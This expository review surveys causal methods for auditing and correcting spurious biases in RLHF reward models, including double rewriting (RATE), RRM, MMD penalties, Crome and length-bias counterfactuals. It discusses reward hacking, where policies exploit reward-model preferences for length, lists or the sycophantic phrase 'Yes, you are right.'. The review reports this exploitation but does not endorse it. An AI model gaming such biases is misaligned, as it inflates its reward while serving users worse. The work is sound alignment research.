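GPT-4o changed more than the instructions allowed. When it shortened film reviews, it also deleted stray HTML tags. It tidied the formatting of informal answers and made their tone slightly more formal. If a reward model gives tidy text higher scores, the single-rewrite estimate includes that difference in the effect of length.

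Reber and colleagues planted typos in film reviews to create this kind of error. The target attribute was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review started with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

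### How the second rewrite cancels the error

The double-rewrite estimate for one answer is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

The original's score no longer appears. The original only supplies the content, and both of the texts being compared come from the rewriter.

Averaging the first expression over all answers that have the attribute estimates the effect on the treated, E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) | W = 1], where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. Averaging the second expression over the remaining answers estimates the effect on the untreated, which is the same formula conditioned on W = 0. For length, the effect on the treated is how much being long changes the reward of long answers on average, and the effect on the untreated is how much becoming long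 would change the reward of short answers on average. The average treatment effect is the mean of the two effects, weighted by each group's share of the answers.

These effects can differ greatly. If 80% of answers are long and length adds 0.1 points to their scores, while lengthening the short ones would add 0.6 points, the overall effect is 0.2. The effect on the untreated seems the most relevant of the three for predicting reward hacking, because a policy that writes short answers could gain 0.6 points by lengthening them.

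The proof that the errors cancel divides an answer's properties into three groups: the target attribute W, properties Z that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language, and properties ξ that it may change, such as typos and formatting. The first assumption is that the changeable properties contribute a separate amount to the score:

R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ)

The second assumption is that the rewriter replaces ξ with a random draw from its own typical style, and that this style is the same whether it adds the attribute or removes it. Let b be the average of B over that style. For an original that has the attribute, the expected scores are

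first rewrite: A(x, 0, Z) + b

second rewrite: A(x, 1, Z) + b

Subtracting the first from the second leaves A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z), the attribute's effect on this answer. If the scores are bounded and the answers are an independent random sample, the average over many answers has no systematic error, and quadrupling the number of answers halves the random error.

A single rewrite gives a biased estimate. Let g be the amount that rewriting adds to an answer's score through ξ alone, which was 2.0 in the vowel example. The single-rewrite estimate is then the true effect minus g for answers with the attribute, and plus g for answers without it. If both groups are equally large and g is the same in both, the errors cancel in the overall average, but the effects on the treated and the untreated are still wrong. In practice the overall average was wrong too. On ELI5, a dataset of forum answers,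 Reber and colleagues found that single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of all three effects of length.

The paper lists the scores that ArmoRM, a highly ranked reward model, gave to eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers and their rewrites. The estimated effects of length on the answers' scores are as follows.

| Subject of the answer | Original | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
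|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooter games | short | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | short | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | short | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation and communism | short | +0.022 | +0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket | long | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity | long | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| Leaving the website Digg | long | +0.024 | −0.003 |
| Nuclear bombs and hurricanes | long | +0.001 | +0.005 |
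| Mean | | +0.019 | +0.002 |

The answer on solid-state drives was an untidy list that scored 0.134. The longer version scored 0.174, but shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of length came from something else. All four short originals scored higher after the rewriter lengthened them and then shortened them again. The long originals scored lower on average after being shortened and then lengthened, so the two errors in the single-rewrite mean add up instead of cancelling. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length on ArmoRM, but they show how large the error can be.

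### Where the assumptions can fail

The lower scores of some long answers suggest that shortening may delete details that a second rewrite cannot restore. The double-rewrite estimate would then describe the effect of lengthening a stripped version of the answer. The first assumption fails if, for example, a typo lowers the score more in a short answer than in a long one. The second fails if the rewriter makes different additional changes in the two directions, such as adding bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer.

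Rewriting twice fails more visibly when the attribute does not fit the text. In a sentiment experiment, one answer described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup, but the dataset classed the answer as not positive. The original answer scored 0.100, and the more positive rewrite scored 0.102. The second rewrite, which should have restored the original sentiment, called the soup "a disappointing example" and scored 0.051. For the effect of making this answer more cheerful, the single-rewrite estimate of 0.002 is more accurate than the double-rewrite estimate of 0.052. Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and say they use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

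Reading samples also revealed that GPT-4o sometimes answered a text phrased as a question instead of rewriting it, and that safety-trained models tended to avoid making answers less helpful. The rewriter also was not given the prompt. This matters little for length but more for helpfulness, because whether an answer is helpful depends on the question.

### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on a case where the answer was roughly known. They used DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, as the reward model. Its score indicates how positive a film review is, so length should have almost no effect on it. They built eleven datasets of about 9,100 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. The proportions shifted step by step until, in the last dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one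 was short.

The naive estimate of the effect of length became large as the planted correlation grew, because by the last dataset, comparing long reviews with short ones was the same as comparing positive reviews with negative ones. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

In another experiment, Reber and colleagues used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to create versions in which helpfulness and complexity were correlated to different degrees. They expected helpfulness to raise ArmoRM's scores by the same amount in every version. The naive estimate of this effect rose with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied least.

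Constant estimates don't prove that RATE is accurate, since a method that always made the same error would also produce them. The sentiment and vowel tests do check accuracy, but only for attributes that should have no effect. None of these experiments tests whether RATE recovers a known, nonzero effect that was deliberately added.

### How much of the length bias is real

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models in use at the time. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that correlations in the test data may have led people to overstate the length bias of one model, FsfairX. NCSOFT, a Korean company, had built a second model to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including its length bias. By RATE's measure, the new model succeeded in removing the length bias, but it also gave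 complex answers lower scores. The third model, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

This also affects corrections. Huang and colleagues used regression to correct the scores of two reward models, including FsfairX, before training policies. If their regression picked up the same correlations, it subtracted more from the scores than length had causally added.

Still, the artefact does not explain all of the bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language models acting as judges. They had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of an answer, then rewrite the result to produce a new baseline. The models preferred the verbose version in 60.1% of pairs, a modest departure from an even split with only 100 questions per feature.

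The effect is clearer for the older reward model in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. That model was no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it strongly favoured correct answers once they were verbose. Fein and colleagues used only single rewrites, but the same Llama model wrote both the concise and the verbose versions, so a difference between writers' styles is a less likely explanation than when GPT-4o rewrites human text.

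Another difficulty is that a verbose rewrite can add content as well as length. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the baseline says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Comparing the two measures the combined effect of length and the extra content. A second rewrite does not separate them, because shortening the answer also removes the content. In the causal terms introduced earlier, content is a mediator, and double rewriting measures the effect of length including the part that passes through content. Measuring a controlled direct effect would require a rewriter that adds words without adding information. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute the method measures.

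### Other ways to control for the rewriter

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) generalize this objection in *Compared to What?*. Any edit to a text makes incidental changes in wording along with the intended change, so the measured effect includes the effects of both. They studied language models that answer questions, and as a control they used a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit of interest. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference could be due to chance.

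A paraphrase used as a control should alter about as much of the text as the edit being tested. In one test, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a Llama model's decisions, and those that altered 60% flipped 14%. With matched paraphrases as the control, only 5 of 120 tests on a medical benchmark still showed a significant effect. The method can still detect real effects. For example, swapping a biography from male to female lowered by about 0.5 the log-odds that a model would label its subject a professor instead of a nurse.

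Double rewriting removes the average shift caused by the rewriter's style. A matched paraphrase shows how much the output moves after any edit of that size, including movements up and down that average out to zero. Estimating the mean effect of length on a score requires double rewriting, while interpreting the change in a single answer requires both controls. Paraphrases may alter the meaning slightly, which makes real effects harder to detect.

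Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define an attribute's effect as the mean difference in reward between two rewritten versions of an answer, much as RATE does. To save money, they usually keep the original as the version without the attribute, since most originals lack it. This brings back the error that comes from comparing a rewrite with an original. They reduce the risk by telling the rewriter not to fix existing mistakes and by using three rewriters from different companies. If all three agree, a quirk of one rewriter is unlikely to explain the result, but a habit they all share still could.

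One-way rewrites are also still used as test data. *VoirDire* (2026) tests language-model judges with GPT-4 rewrites that add rich formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

### From an average effect to a corrected score

The obvious way to turn a measured effect into a correction is to subtract it from every answer that has the attribute:

corrected score = R(x, y) − average effect × W

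This is right for each answer only if the attribute affects all answers equally. But Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, showed no preference for lists on 512 varied prompts and a strong preference for them on 64 requests for how-to guides.

Suppose that lists add 0.6 points to how-to answers and nothing to other answers, and that each type makes up half of the dataset. The average effect is 0.3. Even if this average is estimated exactly, subtracting it from every answer with a list only halves the bonus for lists in how-to answers, to 0.3, and creates a penalty of 0.3 for lists in other answers. With β = 0.1, and two answers that are otherwise equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy is about 20 times as likely to produce the one with a list for how-to questions, and about 20 times as likely to produce the one without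 a list for other questions.

Correcting each answer by its own double-rewrite estimate would avoid this in principle, since the proof holds for individual answers as well as for averages. But it holds only in expectation, and a single pair of rewrites also reflects the rewriter's random choices of wording. The estimates for the eight ELI5 answers range from −0.009 to +0.010, and one pair of rewrites per answer is not enough to tell how much of this variation is real. Averaging over many rewrites of each answer would reduce the noise but would take more computation.

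Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, which is cheap for an audit. At the same rate, one pair of rewrites for each of the 300,000 answers that Huang and colleagues corrected in 30 seconds would cost about $720. With an algorithm such as GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers, so the rewriting would have to continue throughout training. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a compromise that uses lengthening and shortening rewrites to learn how to edit the reward model, then decides for each new dataset which attributes to correct.

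A precise estimate of an attribute's effect does not show whether the attribute should count toward the score. *RATE* measures the effects of helpfulness and length in the same way, but a large effect is desirable for helpfulness and suspect for length. Even for length, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of it.

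Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge 100 of the rewritten pairs for each feature. Of the two model preferences they highlight, the one for lists was stronger, at 89.5% of pairs against 60.1% for verbosity. Yet the reward models agreed with people most often on lists, conflicting with the majority judgement in only about 15% of pairs. They conflicted in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on counterfactual pairs to disfavour each feature, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models had already liked lists about as much as people did.

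## September 2024 to 2025: training reward models on counterfactual answers

Rewriting every answer twice while a policy trains takes a lot of computation and leaves the reward model as biased as before. From September 2024, several groups instead made the correction once, while training the reward model, by changing its training data or loss function. If this works, spurious attributes never influence the score, and the finished model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. However, developers can't adjust the strength of the correction afterwards, as Huang and colleagues could with their constant γ, and they have to retrain the model to correct any bias they discover later.

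### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The earliest of these methods, *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), does not require rewriting answers. It uses a causal graph in which two things can influence a preference label. One is a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and captures how much better one answer serves it. The other is an artefact, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which depends only on the two answers. A good reward model should use only the contextual signal. A model trained on ordinary preference data may not learn to do this, because both answers in every pair respond to the prompt, so the model can rely on artefacts and ignore the prompt.

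Liu and colleagues took each prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and added the preferred and rejected answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. Eight of the new pairs combine one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer is labeled as preferred. The other six contain only borrowed answers and are labeled as ties.

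In the eight new pairs with a winner, borrowed preferred answers lose as often as borrowed rejected ones, so a feature that is common among preferred answers is, on average, equally common among winners and losers. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins about half of these new pairs, and about 51% of the original and new pairs combined.

Balancing the data this way does not guarantee that a reward model will ignore the artefact. The original pairs stay in the data with their original labels, so a model could fit both the original and the added pairs by giving off-topic answers low scores while still rewarding length in on-topic answers. Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the enlarged dataset removes the artefact's influence, but their proof uses only the added pairs.

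The method improved overall accuracy, though later work mostly uses RRM as a baseline. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added new ones, keeping only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They also inserted an artefact, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", before a tenth of the preferred answers. Given answers with and without the phrase, RRM chose those with it less often than the ordinary reward model did.

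### Penalising differences between groups of answers

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the loss function but not the data. They sought counterfactual invariance through one of the testable conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived. Under Wang and colleagues' causal graph, any invariant score must be statistically independent of the spurious attribute.

To measure dependence they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions P and Q:

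MMD(P, Q) = sup (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)])², with x drawn from P and y from Q

A kernel determines the class of functions f over which the supremum is taken. If f could only be the score itself, the MMD would be the squared difference between the two average scores. With a richer class, such as that of a Gaussian kernel, the MMD also reflects differences in spread and shape, and is zero only if the distributions are identical.

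For an attribute with two values, the penalty compares the scores of answers that have the attribute with the scores of those that lack it. Length has too many values for that, so Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and compare every bin with every other:

loss = −E[log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))] + λ × Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′), summed over pairs of bins

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the distributions of scores for short, medium and long answers more alike.

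Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition, so a score can satisfy it and still change when a particular answer gets longer. The penalty can also apply to a score that is already invariant. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, whatever their length, and 60% of long answers are correct but only 30% of short ones. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the penalty is positive, and the model can reduce it only by scoring correctness less accurately. The causal graph excludes this case by assuming that nothing links length to the parts of an answer that length does not affect. Like the independence assumption behind Huang and colleagues' regression, this assumption fails if writers with more to say also write more.

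A second version of the penalty reduces the problem by comparing bins separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers, so longer answers can win more often without a penalty. This conditional version has weaker theoretical support because Veitch and colleagues derive it for cases where the label influences the text, whereas in preference data the text influences the label. Wang and colleagues tested both versions by training Llama-3 8B policies with PPO.

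Their sycophancy test used prompts in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time, then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The measure is coarse, because a policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers on every prompt would score 0%. The user's suggestion was also always correct, so the experiment tests whether the penalty removes a stock phrase, which is much easier than stopping a policy from agreeing with falsehoods.

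In the concept bias experiment, policies learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from three sets of reviews, edited so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The bias measure is zero if mentioning the concept has no effect on the classification. On the Yelp reviews, both penalties worked very well. For the concept of price, the conditional version cut the bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71.5% to 99.0%.

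On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, the conditional penalty reduced the size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2, averaged over three concepts, but accuracy on reviews that mention the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty left more bias, 11.7, but raised accuracy to 88.0%. On Amazon shoe reviews, the conditional penalty improved accuracy and the unconditional one slightly lowered it. The IMDB result is consistent with the criticism that strict invariance distorts the score, although Wang and colleagues leave the cause open. A developer would have to test both versions to find out which one lowers accuracy.

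The experiment on demographic bias used 35,567 preference pairs that mention a demographic group, with the groups sorted into 60 bins, which makes 1,770 distinct comparisons. The trained policies then made decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, which were used to estimate the effects of gender, race and age. When the prompt only hinted at these attributes, the average effect fell from 0.224 with an ordinary reward model to 0.107 with the unconditional penalty. Nearly two thirds of the drop came from age, whose effect fell from 0.261 to 0.036. The effect of race fell only from 0.230 to 0.213.

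In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues plotted results for many combinations of settings. Policies trained with either penalty generally had a better win rate for their length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher among 50 answers to the same prompt.

### Changing one causal attribute at a time

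The MMD penalty works only for spurious attributes that someone has already named. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) name the causal attributes instead, because they argue that these are few while the spurious ones are many and mostly unknown. Their method, Crome, builds its training data as follows.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and lists five attributes that matter for this prompt. For each attribute, it also lists five elements that raise or lower it.
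2. It rewrites the preferred answer once per attribute, making only that attribute worse, and rewrites the rejected answer once per attribute, making only that attribute better. A further query checks each rewrite.
3. An upgraded answer beats its original, and an original beats its degraded version.
4. Two answers to one prompt, original or rewritten, go together with an unrelated question, and the label is a tie.
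5. A reward model trained on the original data scores all the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or is unsure about remain. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. In the version with degraded accuracy, the explanation is that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. In an example of a tie, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy are paired with a question about two serial cable standards.

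Pairs with a winner use the normal preference loss. A tie between answers with a score difference of Δ adds

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. (The formula for the total loss in the paper subtracts this term, which would push tied scores apart, but the explanation beside it makes clear that training should bring them together.)

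The ties are the basis for the claim that Crome protects against spurious attributes that nobody listed. When Gemini makes an answer less accurate, it may also shorten the answer or change its tone. Neither version helps answer a question about serial cables, so labeling them a tie for that question marks every difference between them as irrelevant, including differences that no one has noticed.

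In the first version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also supported the claim with a theorem. It covers an idealised case in which every attribute is either present or absent, the true reward depends on a few causal attributes and their pairwise combinations, and each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute. In this case, the number of spurious attributes affects the error in the fitted reward only through a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would increase the term containing this logarithm by about 40%. The theorem also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but the paper explains elsewhere that this does happen. The 2026 version leaves formal guarantees to future research.

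The global warming example shows this kind of leakage. To make the answer less complete, Gemini emptied the cells in the table's description column, which also made the answer much shorter. Training the reward model to prefer the original therefore rewards length as well as completeness. The five causal attributes in this example also include format and conciseness, although Srivastava and colleagues give format and length as typical spurious attributes. Format is a reasonable choice here because the user asked for a table, but this means the boundary between causal and spurious attributes depends on a language model's judgement of each prompt.

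The ties are supposed to undo such leaks, but they have the same weakness as RRM's. A reward model can give two useless answers equal scores and still score the longer of two useful ones higher. Srivastava and colleagues write that if a model has wrongly learnt to reward bullet points, the ties train it to reward them only when the content is relevant. That would leave the bias in place for the answers a trained policy gives.

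They also tried ties that keep the original prompt, in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but kept the rejected answer's style. The comparison used RewardBench and reWordBench, which edits RewardBench's texts in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as by adding typos or paraphrasing. The figures are gains over RRM in percentage points.

| Training data added to the original pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
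|---|---|---|
| Upgrades and degradations only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| With ties under unrelated questions | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| With ties between paraphrases | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| With ties between answers of matched content | 3.4 | 12.5 |

Training with ties under unrelated questions gave the best ordinary accuracy but slightly less robustness to edits than training without ties. Ties between on-topic answers with matched content improved robustness the most, as expected if the weakness described above is real. Srivastava and colleagues prefer unrelated questions because rewriting never matches the content perfectly, and a tie between answers of unequal quality teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

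### How much depends on the rewriting model

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model, both based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One scores each answer, and the other compares two answers and picks the better one. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
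| RewardBench, scoring model | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench, pairwise model | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| reWordBench, scoring model | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter, pairwise model | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset, pairwise model | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

The gain over RRM is much larger for the pairwise model than for the scoring model, but algorithms such as PPO and GRPO need a score for each answer. The slight loss on held-out pairs is not concerning, because a spurious attribute helps predict labels in the dataset it comes from.

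Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench varied widely by type of edit. In the main run with the pairwise model, it averaged 9.1 points across 23 types, but 5.6 of those points came from three types of jailbreak text, which is meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on code with a losing solution appended to the winning one. Its lead was only 1.6 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, where it did worse than RRM on mathematics and on following precise instructions. With better preference data, its lead on reWordBench was only 1.9 points.

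Used directly as a judge on RewardBench, Gemini was right 85.0% of the time, about three points less often than the Crome model it helped to train. This suggests that Crome does more than copy Gemini's judgement into a smaller model, though Gemini had no list of attributes to work from in this test and might have done better with one. The quality of the rewriting model clearly matters. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B named the attributes and wrote the answers, Crome kept about half of its lead over RRM on RewardBench and less than two fifths of it on reWordBench. Accuracy also dropped clearly when Srivastava and colleagues replaced the causal attributes with five superficial ones, including emoji and length.

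Cost is less of an obstacle, since the rewriting cost about $120 by the paper's estimate, compared with $300 to train the reward model. Giving RRM 50% more data to make up the difference did not improve it.

Crome compares rewrites with originals, so it has the flaws of single rewrites. Its design partly protects against them, because the rewritten answer is preferred when it is an upgrade and rejected when it is a degradation. Gemini's style is therefore a weak predictor of which answer is preferred, at least before the filtering step.

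### Separating length from content

Crome treats length as one of many attributes whose influence the ties should remove. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address length alone in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, first released in November 2025, and use rewrites to separate it from content. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variants. Content-fixed variants keep an answer's meaning but add or remove filler and repetition until it is about as long as the other answer in the pair. Length-fixed variants stay about as long as the original but lose or distort information. Answers count as the same length if they fall in the same one of five length bins, and a trained classifier checks whether the meaning is preserved.

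Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues replace A with A′, which has the same content but is as short as B. If the model now prefers B, they call this a preference flip. They classify a pair as length-biased if more than half of its variants cause a flip, and 47% of the pairs met this test. For these pairs, they train the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to A″, a variant with the same length as A but worse content. The intended ranking is A″ < A′ = A < B.

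This ranking overturns the original label by relying on the reward model whose bias is in question. That is justified only if A′ contains everything in A. If shortening removed a useful example, B may be better than A′ but worse than A, and the original label was right. Noise in the reward model's scores would also produce some flips, because any rewrite changes a noisy score. Kim and colleagues state the assumption that A′ keeps A's content, and concede in their conclusion that the method requires content and length to be cleanly separated.

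The rewriter's style is a bigger risk here than in Crome. In the length-fixed pairs, which make up about half of the training set, the rewritten answer is always the rejected one, so a reward model could reduce its training loss by giving lower scores to text in GPT-4o-mini's style.

Kim and colleagues measured the remaining bias on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which users had preferred a much shorter answer. Their baseline, a three-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with the users only 24.9% of the time. After training on the new pairs, it agreed 49.3% of the time. The strong preference for length is gone, but random guessing would do equally well on this test. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, and guessing gives 50%. At least on these benchmarks, the reward model evidently lost a bias without showing much ability to judge content.

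### Effects on trained policies

Three of the studies trained policies and tested them on AlpacaEval. The studies used different training data, algorithms and comparison models, so only figures from the same study are comparable. All three included ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for quality and length.

| Study | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean answer length (characters) |
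|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, DPO | Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| | ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| | RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| | Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO | Ordinary | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| | ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
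| | Content-fixed and length-fixed pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

RRM's effect on answer length differed between studies. In its original test, answers became 29% shorter than with an ordinary reward model. In the later one, which used a smaller preference dataset and three rounds of training, they became 6% longer. Answers from the policy trained with Crome were only 4% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, even though Crome was far more accurate on pairs where the correct answer was shorter than the wrong one. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was thus a poor guide to the length of the policy's own answers.

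By contrast, the reward model of Kim and colleagues ranked benchmark pairs no better than chance, yet the policy trained with it wrote answers of roughly half the length that won more often, even without any adjustment for length. Brevity alone doesn't explain the wins, since the ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and lost far more. The length-fixed pairs may have taught the reward model to detect missing or distorted information in the kind of answers this policy writes, which RewardBench would not measure. The base model is small and old, so it is uncertain whether a stronger one would show the same gain.

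Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome by best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick to RRM's in 28% of cases when N was 4 and in 45% when N was 32. Ties also became rarer, and Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons with a winner at every N, so the rise is not clear evidence that its advantage grows under heavier optimisation.

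When there were more answers to choose from, every reward model more often selected one that complied with a harmful request. With two answers, this happened about 32% of the time under Crome and 33% under the ordinary reward model. With 32 answers, the rates were 39% and 42%.

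## June 2025 to April 2026: splitting the representation, and what preference data can identify

Crome and similar methods add new answers to the training data because the original pairs may not show which attributes matter. From mid-2025, several groups tried instead to separate causal from spurious attributes inside the reward model. This can work only if preference data contain enough information to tell the two apart.

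Preference data sometimes cannot show which reward is right. Suppose that every correct answer in a dataset is long and every wrong answer is short. A reward of 1 for being correct then matches a reward of 1 for being long on every answer, so the two fit the labels equally well. They differ only on short correct answers and long wrong ones, which the dataset lacks. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The right reward is not identifiable here, because more data of the same kind would still fit both.

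### What the comparisons must contain

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each comparison as an experiment. The treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and the outcome is the label. Each labeller has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every such prompt and pair, which is the label they would give if they saw it. The data contain this label only for the pairs the labeller saw, but a reward model has to predict it for answers that a policy may write later.

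The prediction rests on the three assumptions behind backdoor adjustment, applied to comparisons. Besides consistency, it needs unconfoundedness (another name for ignorability), so that nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a labeller sees and how the labeller judges them, and positivity, so that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the data then determine the difference between two scores:

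r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = σ⁻¹(P(L = 1 | x, y, y′))

Here L = 1 means that the labeller prefers y, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function.

Positivity fails for raw text because most answers appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features, such as truthfulness or tone, captures everything that influences the reward. Then only every combination of features has to be possible, a condition called overlap. A reward model can score a new answer using the labels of earlier answers with the same features. Even this weaker condition is hard to meet, because complete answers are rarely short and answers to professional questions are rarely informal.

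To measure the harm from poor overlap, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and hid both ratings from the reward model. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data.

| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
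|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The usual held-out accuracy hardly changes, while accuracy on pairs that reverse the correlation falls by nearly seven points. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset as it is. Every combination of features was still possible in this experiment, so unlimited data would solve the problem, but a limited dataset has too few pairs in which the two features diverge. Both features should count toward the reward here, so poor overlap can distort a reward model even when neither of the correlated attributes is spurious.

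### When the person who asks also judges

Unconfoundedness concerns who gives the label. In many datasets, the users who write the prompts also judge the answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model trained on their labels may learn that jargon suits such questions, although a patient asking the same thing might prefer plain language.

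Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study uses HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged answers for helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The prompts also differ, because people testing for harmlessness try to provoke harmful answers. An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as harmful requests judged for helpfulness. This let them vary how often a labeller's aim matched the type of prompt, from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%, where the two are unrelated.

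They compared three reward models that all received the labeller's aim. The simplest took it as an extra input. The second built one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. The third added an adversary, a network trained to predict the aim from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to prevent this. The aim stands in for the type of prompt, so hiding it should stop the reward model from using prompt type as a shortcut.

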